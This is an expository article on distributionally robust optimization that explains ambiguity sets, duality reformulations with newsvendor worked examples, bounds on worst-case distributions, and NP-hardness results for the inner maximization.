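# Distributionally robust optimization: when the worst case can be computed, and when sample averages are statistically enough

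## What distributionally robust optimization asks, and what sample averages do instead

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way of choosing a decision, or fitting a statistical model, when the probabilities of the possible outcomes are uncertain. The decision maker specifies a set of plausible probability distributions, finds the highest expected loss each decision could have under any of them, and picks the decision for which that loss is lowest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to statistics, operations research and control theory. Machine learning researchers have since adopted it, because training a model also means making a decision from a finite sample.

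### A stock-ordering problem

The standard example is the newsvendor. A shop buys newspapers in the morning at a cost c of 1 each and sells them at a price p of 4, and unsold papers are worthless by evening. The decision θ is the number of papers to order, the data point z is the day's demand, and the loss is cost minus revenue, so that a negative loss is a profit:

$$\ell(\theta, z) = c\,\theta - p\,\min(\theta, z).$$

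If the shop knew the distribution P of demand, it would minimize the expected loss (the average loss over all possible demands, weighted by their probability). One more paper costs 1 and brings in 4 only if someone wants it, so ordering more raises expected profit until the chance of selling the last paper falls to one in four. The best order is the quantity that demand stays below with probability 1 − c/p, here 75%.

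In practice the shop has only a record of N past days. Sample-average approximation (SAA), which machine learning calls empirical risk minimization, minimizes the average loss over this sample in place of the unknown expected loss. For the newsvendor, this means the shop sorts the past demands and orders the one in position N(1 − c/p), rounded up. If the recorded demands are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 80, then N(1 − c/p) = 5 × 0.75 = 3.75, so the shop orders the fourth value, 50. Over those five days, an order of 50 would have earned 102 a day on average.

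As a forecast, 102 is likely to be too high. For any order fixed in advance, the sample average is right on average. SAA, however, picks the order after seeing the sample, and so tends to pick one that this particular sample happened to suit. Kleywegt and Shapiro, in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, put the argument in one line:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_\theta \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(\theta,z_i)\Big] \;\le\; \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,z)].$$

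The left side is the loss SAA gives on average, and the right side is the lowest expected loss achievable with full knowledge of P. The true expected loss of the SAA decision is at or above the right side. So the loss SAA gives is too low on average, and its decision falls short of the best one. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

A small example shows both gaps. Let demand be 0 or 10 with equal probability. The best order is 10, with an expected profit of 10. With one day of data, SAA orders whatever demand was that day. Its forecast profit is 0 or 30, averaging 15, but the true expected profit of its order is 0 or 10, averaging 5. With two days of data, the average forecast drops to 12.5 and the average true expected profit rises to 7.5. The forecast's bias shrinks steadily as N grows, a general result that Kleywegt and Shapiro credit to earlier work.

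In *Data-Driven Profit Estimation Error in the Newsvendor Model*, Siegel and Wagner (2023) derived a formula for this bias when demand is continuous. The forecast exceeds the true expected profit of the SAA order by about c(1 − c/p)/(N f), where f is the density of demand at the best order. With demand spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the prices above, that comes to 75/N. The best possible profit is 112.5, so the overstatement is roughly 7% with ten observations and less than 1% with a hundred. In their simulations it was 2.4% of true profit for lognormal demand, 3.0% for normal demand, and much more in some cases with exponential demand. Some samples err the other way. In the newsvendor test of *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (2014), the SAA estimate at N = 100 was below the lowest cost attainable with full information 65% of the time.

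SAA is still a reasonable method, since its optimal value converges to the true one under mild conditions as data accumulate. But no single sample size is enough for every problem, as an example by Kleywegt and Shapiro shows. The choice is between option A, option B and doing nothing, which earns 0. Option A earns 1 on an ordinary day and loses 2k on a rare day, which has probability 1/(k + 1). Option B loses 2 on an ordinary day and earns k on a rare one. Doing nothing is best, since A and B both lose money on average. Yet with k/2 samples or fewer, SAA never chooses it, because A looks profitable if the sample has no rare day and B looks profitable if it has at least one. For k = 1,000, the shop would need more than 500 days of records before SAA could find the right answer.

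### The robust problem

DRO replaces the single distribution in the SAA problem by an ambiguity set 𝒰, the set of distributions over which the worst case is taken:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q\in\,\mathcal U}\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,z)].$$

The inner problem is to maximize the expected loss over the distributions in the set, for a fixed decision θ. Strictly, it takes a supremum, since sometimes no distribution in the set attains the highest value. The outer problem is to minimize the resulting worst-case expected loss over θ.

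Two extreme choices of 𝒰 recover familiar methods. If 𝒰 contains only the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/N on each observation, the problem is SAA. If 𝒰 contains every distribution on some range of outcomes, the worst one puts all its weight on the worst outcome, and the problem becomes ordinary robust optimization, which Soyster proposed in 1973. For the newsvendor, that outcome is zero demand, so the best decision is to order nothing. The useful sets lie in between, and researchers have mostly built them in three ways.

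### Three families of ambiguity set

**Moment sets**, the oldest family, contain all distributions whose mean, variance or similar summary statistics meet stated conditions. Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper, which most accounts treat as the first work on DRO, solved the newsvendor problem for all nonnegative demand distributions with a given mean and variance. For the five recorded demands, which have mean 44 and variance 424, Scarf's solution is to order about 56. This guarantees an expected profit of at least 96 under any such distribution, and it shows that a robust order can be larger than SAA's, which is 50 here.

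Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, addressed the objection that nobody knows the mean and variance exactly. Their set of distributions lets the mean lie anywhere in an ellipsoid around its estimate and puts an upper bound on the covariance matrix. They showed that the resulting problem can be solved efficiently for a wide range of cost functions.

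The other objection is that very different distributions share the same moments. In the example, the worst case for an order of 56 is a demand of about 32 on three days in four and about 80 on the rest. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, regard such two-point worst cases as a reason to use something other than moments, and cite evidence that the resulting orders do badly under more likely demand. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, reply that the order quantity matters in practice, not the distribution that produced it. That seems right, but only data or further assumptions can show whether the order is any good.

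**Divergence balls** start from a reference distribution, usually the empirical one, and contain every distribution whose probabilities differ from it by no more than a radius τ. The measure of difference is a φ-divergence. At each observed point, take the ratio of the new weight to the old one, apply a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0, and average the results under the old weights. If q₁, …, q_N are the new weights on the N observations, the divergence is

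$$D_\varphi(Q) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \varphi(N q_i).$$

Taking φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, (t − 1)² gives chi-squared and |t − 1|/2 gives total variation. The distributions in a divergence ball reweight the observed points. For an order of 50 and a chi-squared ball with τ = 0.04, the worst distribution raises the weight on the day with demand 20 from 20% to 26% and lowers the weight on the two best days to 16% each. Expected profit falls from 102 to about 93. *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2013) showed that such balls are natural confidence sets for unknown probabilities, and that robust linear problems over them are tractable for most of the usual choices of φ.

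Reweighting the sample cannot put probability on an unobserved demand. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) points out that if true demand is continuous, a Kullback–Leibler ball around the sample contains the true distribution with probability zero, however large its radius. Some other divergences do allow weight on unseen points if their definition is extended. A divergence also ignores how close two outcomes are to each other. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with the gray levels of a slightly washed-out photograph. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from that photograph is 5.05 to the true picture but only 2.33 to an almost black, useless version, so any ball large enough to contain the true picture also contains the black one.

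**Wasserstein balls** measure how far probability has to travel. A common picture is two piles of dirt: the Wasserstein distance is the least cost of reshaping one into the other, where moving a unit of dirt costs the distance it moves. In symbols,

$$W(Q,P) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\|z-z'\|,$$

where π ranges over all joint distributions that have Q and P as their marginals, that is, over all plans for moving one pile onto the other. Variants charge a power of the distance. On this measure the photograph comes out the right way round, at 30.7 for the true picture and 84.0 for the black one.

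Gao and Kleywegt showed that when a worst-case distribution exists in the ball of radius r around the sample, there is one that moves each observation to a new place with its weight unchanged, except for at most one observation, which it splits in two. For an order of 50 and r = 3, one worst case turns the day with demand 50 into a day with demand 35. This moves a fifth of the weight by 15 units and lowers expected profit to 90. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) showed that convex optimization can solve the inner problem over such balls for many losses of practical interest. Earlier methods had relied on global search with no guarantee of finding the optimum.

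Every lost sale costs the newsvendor 4, so for small r the Wasserstein worst case adds the same 4r to the loss of every order near 50. Adding a constant does not move the minimum, so the robust order is still 50. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (2021) notes this equivalence of SAA and Wasserstein DRO for the newsvendor. The two methods tied for last place in the experiments of *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026), which scored methods on 10,000 test distributions.

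### What makes a problem easy or hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. With an input of size 100, a method that needs n² steps takes 10,000, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰, too many to run in practice. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it to a given accuracy in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and a problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. NP-hardness applies to a whole class of instances, so an NP-hard problem can still have large, useful subclasses that are easy to solve.

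Convexity is the usual reason these problems can be solved efficiently. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A point on such a graph that is lowest among its neighbors is also lowest overall. The newsvendor loss is convex in θ because it is the larger of two straight lines, (c − p)θ and cθ − pz. When the loss is convex in θ, the sample average is too, and the work of solving the SAA problem grows only linearly with the number of samples, according to the lecture slides in Stanford's *Stochastic Programming*.

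The outer problem inherits this property whatever the ambiguity set. Take two decisions and the point halfway between them, and let Q be a worst distribution at the halfway point. Under Q, the expected loss there is at most the average of Q's expected losses at the two ends, because averaging convex functions gives a convex function. Those in turn are at most the worst-case losses at the two ends. Hence the worst-case loss is convex in θ. (For neural networks, whose loss is not convex in θ, the argument is not available, but then plain SAA has no such guarantee either.)

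When the loss is convex in θ, any method for the outer problem still needs the worst case at each decision it tries. Finding it requires a search over distributions, with infinitely many unknowns when z is continuous. Duality can often turn this search into a minimization over one or two multipliers. Convexity in θ does not remove the remaining difficulty, which depends on the shape of the loss in z. Even when the true distribution is known, computing an expected loss exactly can be #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of any problem in NP. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that this happens even for the positive part of a linear function under a uniform distribution on a cube, so a robust problem is sometimes easier than the problem it replaces.

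Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy with a given probability, and it is separate from computing time. For an ordinary average of values between −B and B, on the order of B²/ε² samples are enough for accuracy ε, whatever the distribution. With B = 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives 738 samples for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, and four times as many for half the error. Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, shows that both the B²/ε² rate and its independence from the distribution can fail when a worst case over a divergence ball replaces the average.

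Li's title also shows how the vocabulary can mislead. It uses "sample average approximation" for the robust objective with the empirical distribution in place of the unknown reference distribution. This is still a worst case, computed around the sample, whereas SAA in the sense above minimizes the plain average. Calling it the SAA of the robust objective avoids the ambiguity. A theorem that this approximation is accurate does not establish whether plain SAA would have made a better or worse decision.

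Anyone considering DRO therefore needs to know whether an algorithm can compute the worst case for the given loss and ambiguity set, how many samples an accurate estimate of it needs, and whether the resulting decision has a lower true expected loss than the SAA decision. A favorable answer to one implies little about the others. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*, observe that robust solutions sometimes do better than SAA on new data but are not guaranteed to.

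## How duality replaces the search over distributions

For a fixed decision θ, the expected loss is linear in the distribution Q, so an equal mixture of two distributions has the average of their expected losses. The inner problem therefore optimizes a linear function over a convex set. It can have infinitely many unknowns but has few constraints, often just a total probability of one and a limit on the distance from the reference distribution. Duality assigns a multiplier to each constraint and searches over the multipliers instead.

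### Charging for distance

Write D(Q) for the distance of Q from the reference distribution, ρ for the largest distance allowed, and V(ρ) for the worst-case expected loss. Now drop the limit and charge λ ≥ 0 for every unit of distance:

$$G(\lambda) = \sup_Q\,\big\{\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,z)] - \lambda D(Q)\big\}.$$

For every λ ≥ 0, any Q with D(Q) ≤ ρ has expected loss at most G(λ) + λD(Q), which is at most G(λ) + λρ. The worst case V(ρ) is therefore at most G(λ) + λρ. This result, called weak duality, needs almost no assumptions. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest of these upper bounds.

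Strong duality means that the lowest bound equals V(ρ). Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove it for transport distances by treating V as a function of ρ. If one distribution is at distance ρ₁ and another at ρ₂, their mixture is no farther away than the average of the two distances, and its expected loss is the average of theirs, so V is concave. For a given λ, the bound λρ + G(λ) is the lowest straight line of slope λ that stays above the graph of V. A concave function is the lower envelope of such lines everywhere except possibly at the end of its range, here ρ = 0. The best λ is the slope of V at ρ, the rate at which the worst case rises as the ball grows. Kuhn and colleagues extend the same strategy to moment sets and divergence balls.

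### The dual of a divergence ball

Let ℓᵢ = ℓ(θ, zᵢ) be the loss at the i-th observation and tᵢ = Nqᵢ the ratio of its new weight to its old one. The inner problem is

$$\max_{t\ge 0}\; \frac1N\sum_i t_i\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1N\sum_i\varphi(t_i)\le\tau,\qquad \frac1N\sum_i t_i = 1.$$

Charge λ ≥ 0 for the divergence and μ, of either sign, for the total weight. The objective becomes

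$$\lambda\tau+\mu+\frac1N\sum_i\big[t_i(\ell_i-\mu)-\lambda\varphi(t_i)\big].$$

Each tᵢ now appears in a single term, so N separate one-variable problems replace the joint one. Their solutions have a standard name. The convex conjugate of φ is

$$\varphi^*(s) = \sup_{t\ge0}\{st-\varphi(t)\},$$

the highest profit from choosing t when each unit earns s and the total cost is φ(t). The maximum of the i-th term is then (λφ)\*(ℓᵢ − μ), which equals λφ\*((ℓᵢ − μ)/λ) when λ is positive. The dual problem is

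$$\min_{\lambda\ge0,\;\mu}\;\; \lambda\tau+\mu+\mathbb E_P\big[(\lambda\varphi)^*(\ell(\theta,z)-\mu)\big],$$

where P is the reference distribution. It has two unknowns, whatever the number of observations. Ben-Tal and colleagues developed this theory for discrete reference distributions, and Kuhn and colleagues credit Shapiro with the extension to general ones.

The newsvendor order of 50 makes a quick check. The losses over the five days are −30, −70, −110, −150 and −150, with mean −102 and variance 2,176. For the chi-squared divergence the conjugate is s + s²/4 when s ≥ −2. If that condition holds at every data point, the dual objective simplifies to

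$$\lambda\tau - 102 + \frac{2176+(\mu+102)^2}{4\lambda}.$$

The best μ is −102. With τ = 0.04 the best λ is about 117, and the value is −92.7, which matches the worst-case profit of about 93 found earlier by reweighting the days. The condition holds, since the smallest value of (ℓᵢ − μ)/λ is about −0.41.

Strong duality holds here whenever τ > 0 and φ is finite on an interval around 1. The reference distribution has divergence zero, so it satisfies the limit strictly, which is Slater's condition. At τ = 0 the ball contains only the reference distribution, and the chi-squared objective above becomes −102 + 2176/(4λ) at the best μ. As λ grows, this approaches the sample average of −102 but never reaches it, so the dual has the right value but no minimizer.

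### Weight on outcomes outside the sample

The derivation allowed weight only on observed points, which gives what Kuhn and colleagues call a restricted divergence ball. The generalized definition of a φ-divergence lets Q put mass where the reference distribution has none, and each unit of that mass adds the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows to the divergence.

| Divergence | φ(t) | Conjugate φ\*(s) | Charge per unit of new mass |
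|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | t log t | exp(s − 1) | infinite |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | s + s²/4 for s ≥ −2, otherwise −1 | infinite |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | max(s, −1/2) for s ≤ 1/2, otherwise infinite | 1/2 |
| Burg entropy (Kullback–Leibler with its arguments swapped) | t − 1 − log t | −log(1 − s) for s < 1, otherwise infinite | 1 |

An infinite charge rules out new mass, so for the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences the restricted and generalized balls are the same. For total variation and Burg entropy they differ. Write φ∞ for the charge. An amount m of mass at a new point z adds m(ℓ(θ,z) − μ − λφ∞) to the priced objective. If the bracket were positive at any possible outcome, a larger m would push the objective up without limit. The dual of the generalized ball therefore has the same objective and one additional requirement,

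$$\ell(\theta,z)\;\le\;\mu+\lambda\varphi_\infty \quad\text{for every } z\in\mathcal Z,$$

where 𝒵 is the set of all possible outcomes.

Allowing probability on unseen outcomes can lower the worst case a lot. With the earlier order of 50, consider a total variation ball with τ = 0.1, which allows 10% of the probability to move. In the restricted ball, the worst move is from the days that earn 150 to the day with demand 20, which earns 30, and expected profit falls from 102 to 90. In the generalized ball, the same 10% can move to a demand of zero, which loses 50, and expected profit falls to 82. With a loss such as z² on the whole real line, the generalized worst case is infinite for every positive τ, because the penalty for new mass does not depend on how far away it lands. Gao and Kleywegt object to Burg entropy balls for this reason. Restricted balls have the opposite problem of ignoring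 unseen outcomes, and Li shows that this also makes the worst case hard to estimate from samples when the penalty is finite.

### The dual of a Wasserstein ball

The type-p Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the p-th root of the smallest average of d(z, z′)^p over all ways of moving mass from points z′ of one to points z of the other. Here p is a number of at least 1, not the newsvendor's price. A ball of radius r therefore limits this smallest average to r^p.

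Any plan within this budget sends the weight 1/N at each observation zᵢ to some distribution Qᵢ of destinations, and the new distribution Q is the average of the Qᵢ. If transport costs λ per unit, the priced objective is

$$\lambda r^p+\frac1N\sum_i \mathbb E_{z\sim Q_i}\big[\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda\, d(z,z_i)^p\big].$$

Again the problem separates. An average over destinations cannot exceed the value at the best destination, and a plan can come as close to that value as one likes by sending all the mass to one good point. So each search over a distribution Qᵢ becomes a search over a single point z, and the dual is

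$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\; \lambda r^p+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\sup_{z\in\mathcal Z}\big[\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda\, d(z,z_i)^p\big].$$

For a general reference distribution P, an expectation over P replaces the average. Moving from distributions to single points then means choosing a destination for every point of a continuum, and this choice must be regular enough (measurable) for the expectation to be defined. Zhang and colleagues show that the formula holds at every positive radius exactly when the supremum and expectation can be exchanged for every positive λ. The exchange is valid for an empirical distribution on any of the usual spaces, and for all Borel distributions on a complete separable metric space, such as Euclidean space. Their proof needs only weak assumptions about the loss, whereas the earlier proof by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assumed an empirical reference distribution, a convex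 set of outcomes and a piecewise concave loss.

### A worked example with two data points

Let the sample consist of the points 0 and 2, the loss at a fixed decision be z², the distance be type-2, the radius be 1, and 𝒵 be the whole real line. The sample average of the loss is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

For the data point 0, the supremum is over z² − λz² = (1 − λ)z². It is infinite if λ < 1, and it is 0, attained at z = 0, if λ > 1. For the data point 2, the function is z² − λ(z − 2)². When λ > 1 it is a downward parabola, and setting its derivative to zero gives z = 2λ/(λ − 1) and a maximum of 4λ/(λ − 1). (At λ = 1 it is the line 4z − 4, which has no upper limit.) The dual is therefore

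$$\min_{\lambda>1}\;\; \lambda+\frac12\cdot 0+\frac12\cdot\frac{4\lambda}{\lambda-1}
\;=\;\min_{\lambda>1}\;\; \lambda+2+\frac{2}{\lambda-1}.$$

The derivative 1 − 2/(λ − 1)² is zero at λ = 1 + √2, about 2.41, and the value there is 3 + 2√2 = (√2 + 1)², about 5.83.

The solution also gives the worst-case distribution. The point 0 stays where it is, and the point 2 moves to 2λ/(λ − 1) = 2 + √2, about 3.41. Half the mass moves a distance of √2, so the average squared distance is ½ × 2 = 1, which uses up the budget. The expected loss is ½(2 + √2)² = 3 + 2√2, the same as the dual value. Because the dual value is an upper bound on the expected loss and this distribution attains it, both are optimal.

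Other values of λ give correct but looser upper bounds. Both λ = 2 and λ = 3 give 6, which is about 3% too high. For a slightly larger ball, the optimal λ of 2.41 approximates the increase in the worst case per unit of r². If r² rises from 1 to 1.1, the predicted increase is 0.24, and the exact worst case rises from 5.83 to 6.07.

### When the transport dual fails

The example depends on the order p = 2. With a type-1 ball, the transport cost grows linearly with distance while the loss grows quadratically. Moving a small fraction ε of the mass from 0 to r/ε has a transport cost of only r but adds r²/ε to the expected loss, which grows without bound as ε shrinks. The worst case is therefore infinite for every positive radius. The dual value is also infinite because all its suprema are, so strong duality holds, but the robust problem is useless. Gao and Kleywegt therefore advise choosing p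 so that the loss grows no faster than the p-th power of the distance.

At radius 0 the worst case and the dual value can differ. The ball contains only the sample, so the worst case for z² in the example is the sample average of 2, while the type-1 dual is still infinite. A gap can also occur when the loss is bounded. Zhang and colleagues give the case of a single data point at 0 and a loss that is 0 at z = 0 and 1 everywhere else. The expected loss at radius 0 is 0, but the worst case at any positive radius is 1, because moving the point any distance raises the loss to 1. The dual is continuous in the radius, so it cannot reproduce this jump and gives 1 at radius 0 as well. Zhang and colleagues rule out such gaps by requiring ℓ(z) − ℓ(zᵢ) to stay below some continuous concave function of the transport cost that is zero at zero cost.

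### The dual of a moment set

For a moment set the natural prices are on the moments themselves. Let f₁, …, f_m be the functions whose expectations the set constrains, such as z and z², and let 𝓕 be the set of allowed values for those expectations. Kuhn and colleagues give the dual as

$$\min_{\lambda_0,\dots,\lambda_m}\; \lambda_0+\sup_{u\in\mathcal F}\sum_j\lambda_j u_j
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
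\lambda_0+\sum_j\lambda_j f_j(z)\ge\ell(\theta,z)\;\;\text{for every } z\in\mathcal Z.$$

The left side of the constraint is a function that lies above the loss everywhere. Its expectation depends only on the moments, so it is an upper bound on the expected loss under every distribution in the set. If the mean and variance are known exactly, the dual problem is to find the quadratic function above the loss that has the smallest expectation.

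Scarf's newsvendor order from the previous section shows how this works. For an order of about 55.9, the loss is a downward-sloping line up to a demand of 55.9 and is flat at −167.7 after that. The best quadratic is

$$\frac{(z-79.7)^2}{23.8}-167.7,$$

which touches the sloping part at a demand of about 32 and the flat part at about 80, and is above the loss everywhere else. With mean 44 and variance 424, the squared term has expectation 424 + 35.7², or about 1,696. Dividing by 23.8 and subtracting 167.7 gives about −96, which is Scarf's guaranteed profit of 96.

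Strong duality needs more care here than for balls. The usual conditions are that 𝓕 is convex and compact and contains a point in the relative interior of the set of moments that distributions on 𝒵 can have. The interior condition fails if 𝒵 is the nonnegative half-line and the mean must be 0. The only such distribution puts all its mass at 0, so if the loss is again 0 at z = 0 and 1 elsewhere, the worst case is 0. But a line λ₀ + λ₁z that is at least 1 at every positive z must have λ₀ ≥ 1, so the dual value is 1.

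This interior condition is often hard to verify, because the set of possible moments rarely has an explicit description. For convex problems, *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2021) replaces it with compactness or Slater conditions on the functions that define the ambiguity set. A modeler can check these directly, in some cases by solving a convex optimization problem.

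### Why the worst case needs few points

Scarf's quadratic touches the loss at the two demands of his worst-case distribution. A distribution that attains the dual bound cannot put mass where the quadratic is strictly above the loss, because its expected loss would then be less than the bound. More generally, m exact moment conditions and a total probability of one make m + 1 linear constraints, and when a worst-case distribution exists, there is also one supported on at most m + 1 points.

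A similar argument shows why the Wasserstein worst cases of the previous section split at most one observation. At the optimal λ, a worst-case distribution sends the mass of zᵢ only to points that maximize ℓ(θ,z) − λd(z, zᵢ)^p. Among these maximizers, the loss is a constant plus λ times the transport cost, so only the total cost matters and it is enough to consider the nearest and the farthest. Choosing the fraction of each observation's mass that goes to the nearer point is then a linear program with N variables between 0 and 1 and one budget constraint. It has an optimal solution in which at most one variable is strictly between 0 and 1. Every other observation's mass goes to a single point, so this worst-case distribution has at most N + 1 points.

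As an example of a split, suppose the shop counts a day as bad if demand is 35 or less, and wants the worst-case probability of a bad day in a type-1 ball of radius 3. In the sample it is 40%, from the demands 20 and 30. The shortest move that raises it is moving the fifth of the weight at 40 to 35, which uses 5/5 = 1 of the radius. The next shortest is moving the fifth at 50 to 35, which would use 15/5 = 3, and only 2 are left. So two thirds of the weight at 50 moves and one third stays, and the probability of a bad day rises to 73%. The optimal λ in the dual is 1/15. At that value, moving the weight at 50 and leaving it there are equally good, which is why a split can be optimal.

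*Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee, 2026) reports that earlier work bounded the number of points needed in a worst-case distribution by N + 3 and then N + 2, before Gao and Kleywegt reached N + 1. Although a worst-case distribution with at most N + 1 points exists, the standard convex reformulation can return one with up to KN points when the loss is the maximum of K concave pieces. The paper gives an efficient method for finding one with N + 1, which treats the inner problem as dividing the transport budget among the data points.

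These bounds are for a fixed decision. A distribution that is worst overall, meaning that no decision does well against it, can need more points. For the same class of losses and a decision with n components, Chen and colleagues prove that N + n + 1 or KN points, whichever is smaller, are always enough, and that this bound cannot be improved in general.

This assumes that a worst-case distribution exists, and it may not. Gao and Kleywegt consider a single data point at 0, outcomes on the nonnegative half-line, a type-1 ball of radius r, and a loss of max(0, z − a) with a > 0. Moving a fraction ε of the mass to r/ε gives an expected loss of r − εa, which approaches r as ε shrinks, but no distribution in the ball attains r. The dual still gives the correct supremum, r. A worst-case distribution exists if the optimal λ is strictly larger than the growth rate of the loss relative to d^p. In the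 class that Chen and colleagues study, one exists if p > 1, or if p = 1 and either the loss grows more slowly than the distance or the set of outcomes is bounded.

### The remaining supremum

Each dual is a minimization, so we can combine it with the outer problem into one minimization over θ and the multipliers. If the loss is convex in θ, the combined problem is jointly convex in θ and the multipliers. For a Wasserstein ball, ℓ(θ,z) − λd(z, zᵢ)^p is convex in θ and linear in λ for each fixed z, and taking the supremum over z preserves convexity. For a divergence ball, the conjugate term is convex and increasing in the loss, which also preserves convexity.

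With a restricted divergence ball, evaluating the merged objective means computing N losses and applying a formula, so the main remaining difficulty is choosing a good algorithm. The other duals still require a search over outcomes. The generalized divergence ball requires the highest loss over 𝒵. The moment dual requires checking that its function is at least as large as the loss at every z, which means maximizing the loss minus that function. The Wasserstein dual requires the largest value of ℓ(θ,z) − λd(z, zᵢ)^p over z for every data point and every trial value of θ and λ.

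In the two-point example, maximizing over z only meant finding the top of a parabola. When the loss has many peaks in z, such as a neural network's loss as a function of its input, the penalized function can have many peaks too. An algorithm that climbs to the nearest peak may then stop well below the highest one, in which case its result is too low and is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst case. Duality removes the search over distributions, but the global maximization over z remains, and it is NP-hard for some losses.

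## Why the worst case can be hard to compute

After applying duality, we still have to maximize over outcomes z. This is easy when the loss is concave in z, because any local maximum is then a global maximum. But many useful losses are convex in z. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, and a box in m dimensions has 2^m corners. For some losses, every known exact method takes time that grows exponentially with m.

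### A quadratic loss on a cube

The Max-Cut problem gives a short proof that the search can be NP-hard. The input is a network of m nodes, with a weight w_ij ≥ 0 on the link between nodes i and j. The task is to split the nodes into two groups so that the links running between the groups have the largest possible total weight. Richard Karp included the problem in his 1972 list of 21 NP-complete problems. To turn it into an inner problem, let the outcomes be the points of the cube [−1, 1]^m and take the loss

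$$\ell(z)=\tfrac14\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}(z_i-z_j)^2.$$

The longest distance inside this cube is its diagonal, which has Euclidean length 2√m. No transport plan can move mass farther than that, so a Wasserstein ball with a radius of at least 2√m contains every distribution on the cube, whatever the data. The worst of these puts all its mass where the loss ℓ is highest, so the inner problem is to maximize ℓ over the cube. Hanasusanto and Kuhn (2017), in *Conic Programming Reformulations of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Linear Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, point out that for any loss on a closed and bounded support, DRO becomes ordinary robust optimization above a certain radius.

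The loss is convex in each coordinate when the others are fixed, so its maximum over that coordinate is attained at −1 or 1. Moving the coordinates one at a time to whichever endpoint gives the higher loss never lowers it, so some corner of the cube attains the maximum. At a corner, (z_i − z_j)² is 4 if nodes i and j are on opposite sides of the cut and 0 if they are on the same side, so the loss equals the weight of the cut. A polynomial-time algorithm that computed this worst case for every choice of weights would solve Max-Cut, so the inner problem is NP-hard.

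For a triangle with unit weights, the corner (1, 1, −1) separates the third node from the other two. Two of the three squared differences are 4, so the loss is (0 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2. This is the worst case because no split can cut all three links. The corners (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) give 0, and the other six all give 2.

A local search can get stuck even on a ring of four nodes. The best split alternates around the ring and cuts all four links, for a loss of 4. The corner (1, 1, −1, −1) cuts only two links, for a loss of 2. Moving any single coordinate inward from this corner lowers the loss at first (with the first coordinate at 0, the loss is 1.5). The corner is a strict local maximum, so an uphill method that reaches it stops there and returns half the true worst case.

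The proof depends on the bounded support. Suppose the triangle example has one data point at the origin and a type-2 ball of radius √3. Every point of the cube is within √3 of the origin, so the worst case on the cube is still 2. If z can be any point in three-dimensional space, the worst case is 2.25, which can be computed from the largest eigenvalue of a 3 × 3 matrix. Standard software computes such eigenvalues quickly even when m is in the thousands.

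Other ambiguity sets can require the same search. A moment set with no conditions on the moments contains every distribution on the cube, so its worst case is the largest cut. A generalized total variation ball allows a fraction τ of the probability to move anywhere, so with one data point at the origin, where the loss is 0, the worst case is τ times the largest cut. Computing it is therefore NP-hard for every τ between 0 and 1. Restricted divergence balls avoid this search because they only reweight the N observed losses.

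### When the loss is itself the value of a linear program

In a two-stage problem, the decision maker chooses θ, then observes z, and then takes a corrective action y at the lowest possible cost. A power company schedules its plants a day ahead, for instance, and buys extra electricity when demand turns out high. If the correction is a linear program, the loss has the form

$$\ell(\theta,z)=c^\top\theta+\min_y\{q^\top y:\;Wy\ge T(\theta)z+h(\theta)\}.$$

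The newsvendor problem is the smallest example. Its loss is (c − p)θ plus the minimum of py subject to y ≥ θ − z and y ≥ 0, where y is the number of unsold papers.

For a given z, a linear programming solver computes this loss quickly. To see its shape as a function of z, replace the minimization by its own dual, which maximizes (T(θ)z + h(θ))ᵀπ over the polyhedron of vectors π ≥ 0 with Wᵀπ = q. If the second stage always has a solution of finite cost, the loss is the largest of a finite number of linear functions of z, one for each corner of that polyhedron. It is therefore convex in z, and the number of pieces can be enormous. A sum of 30 terms of the form max(aᵀz − b, 0) is the maximum of 2³⁰ linear functions, about a billion. (If z affects only the cost vector q, the loss is a minimum of linear functions, hence concave in z, and the search is easy.)

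Hanasusanto and Kuhn proved that the two-stage problem over a Wasserstein ball is NP-hard even if z affects only the constraints and the allowed decisions are described by a list of linear inequalities. The proof uses a bounded support and a radius at least as large as the support's diameter, which gives a two-stage robust linear program, and earlier work had shown that problem to be NP-hard. The proof does not cover the small radii that a modeler with a reasonable amount of data would use.

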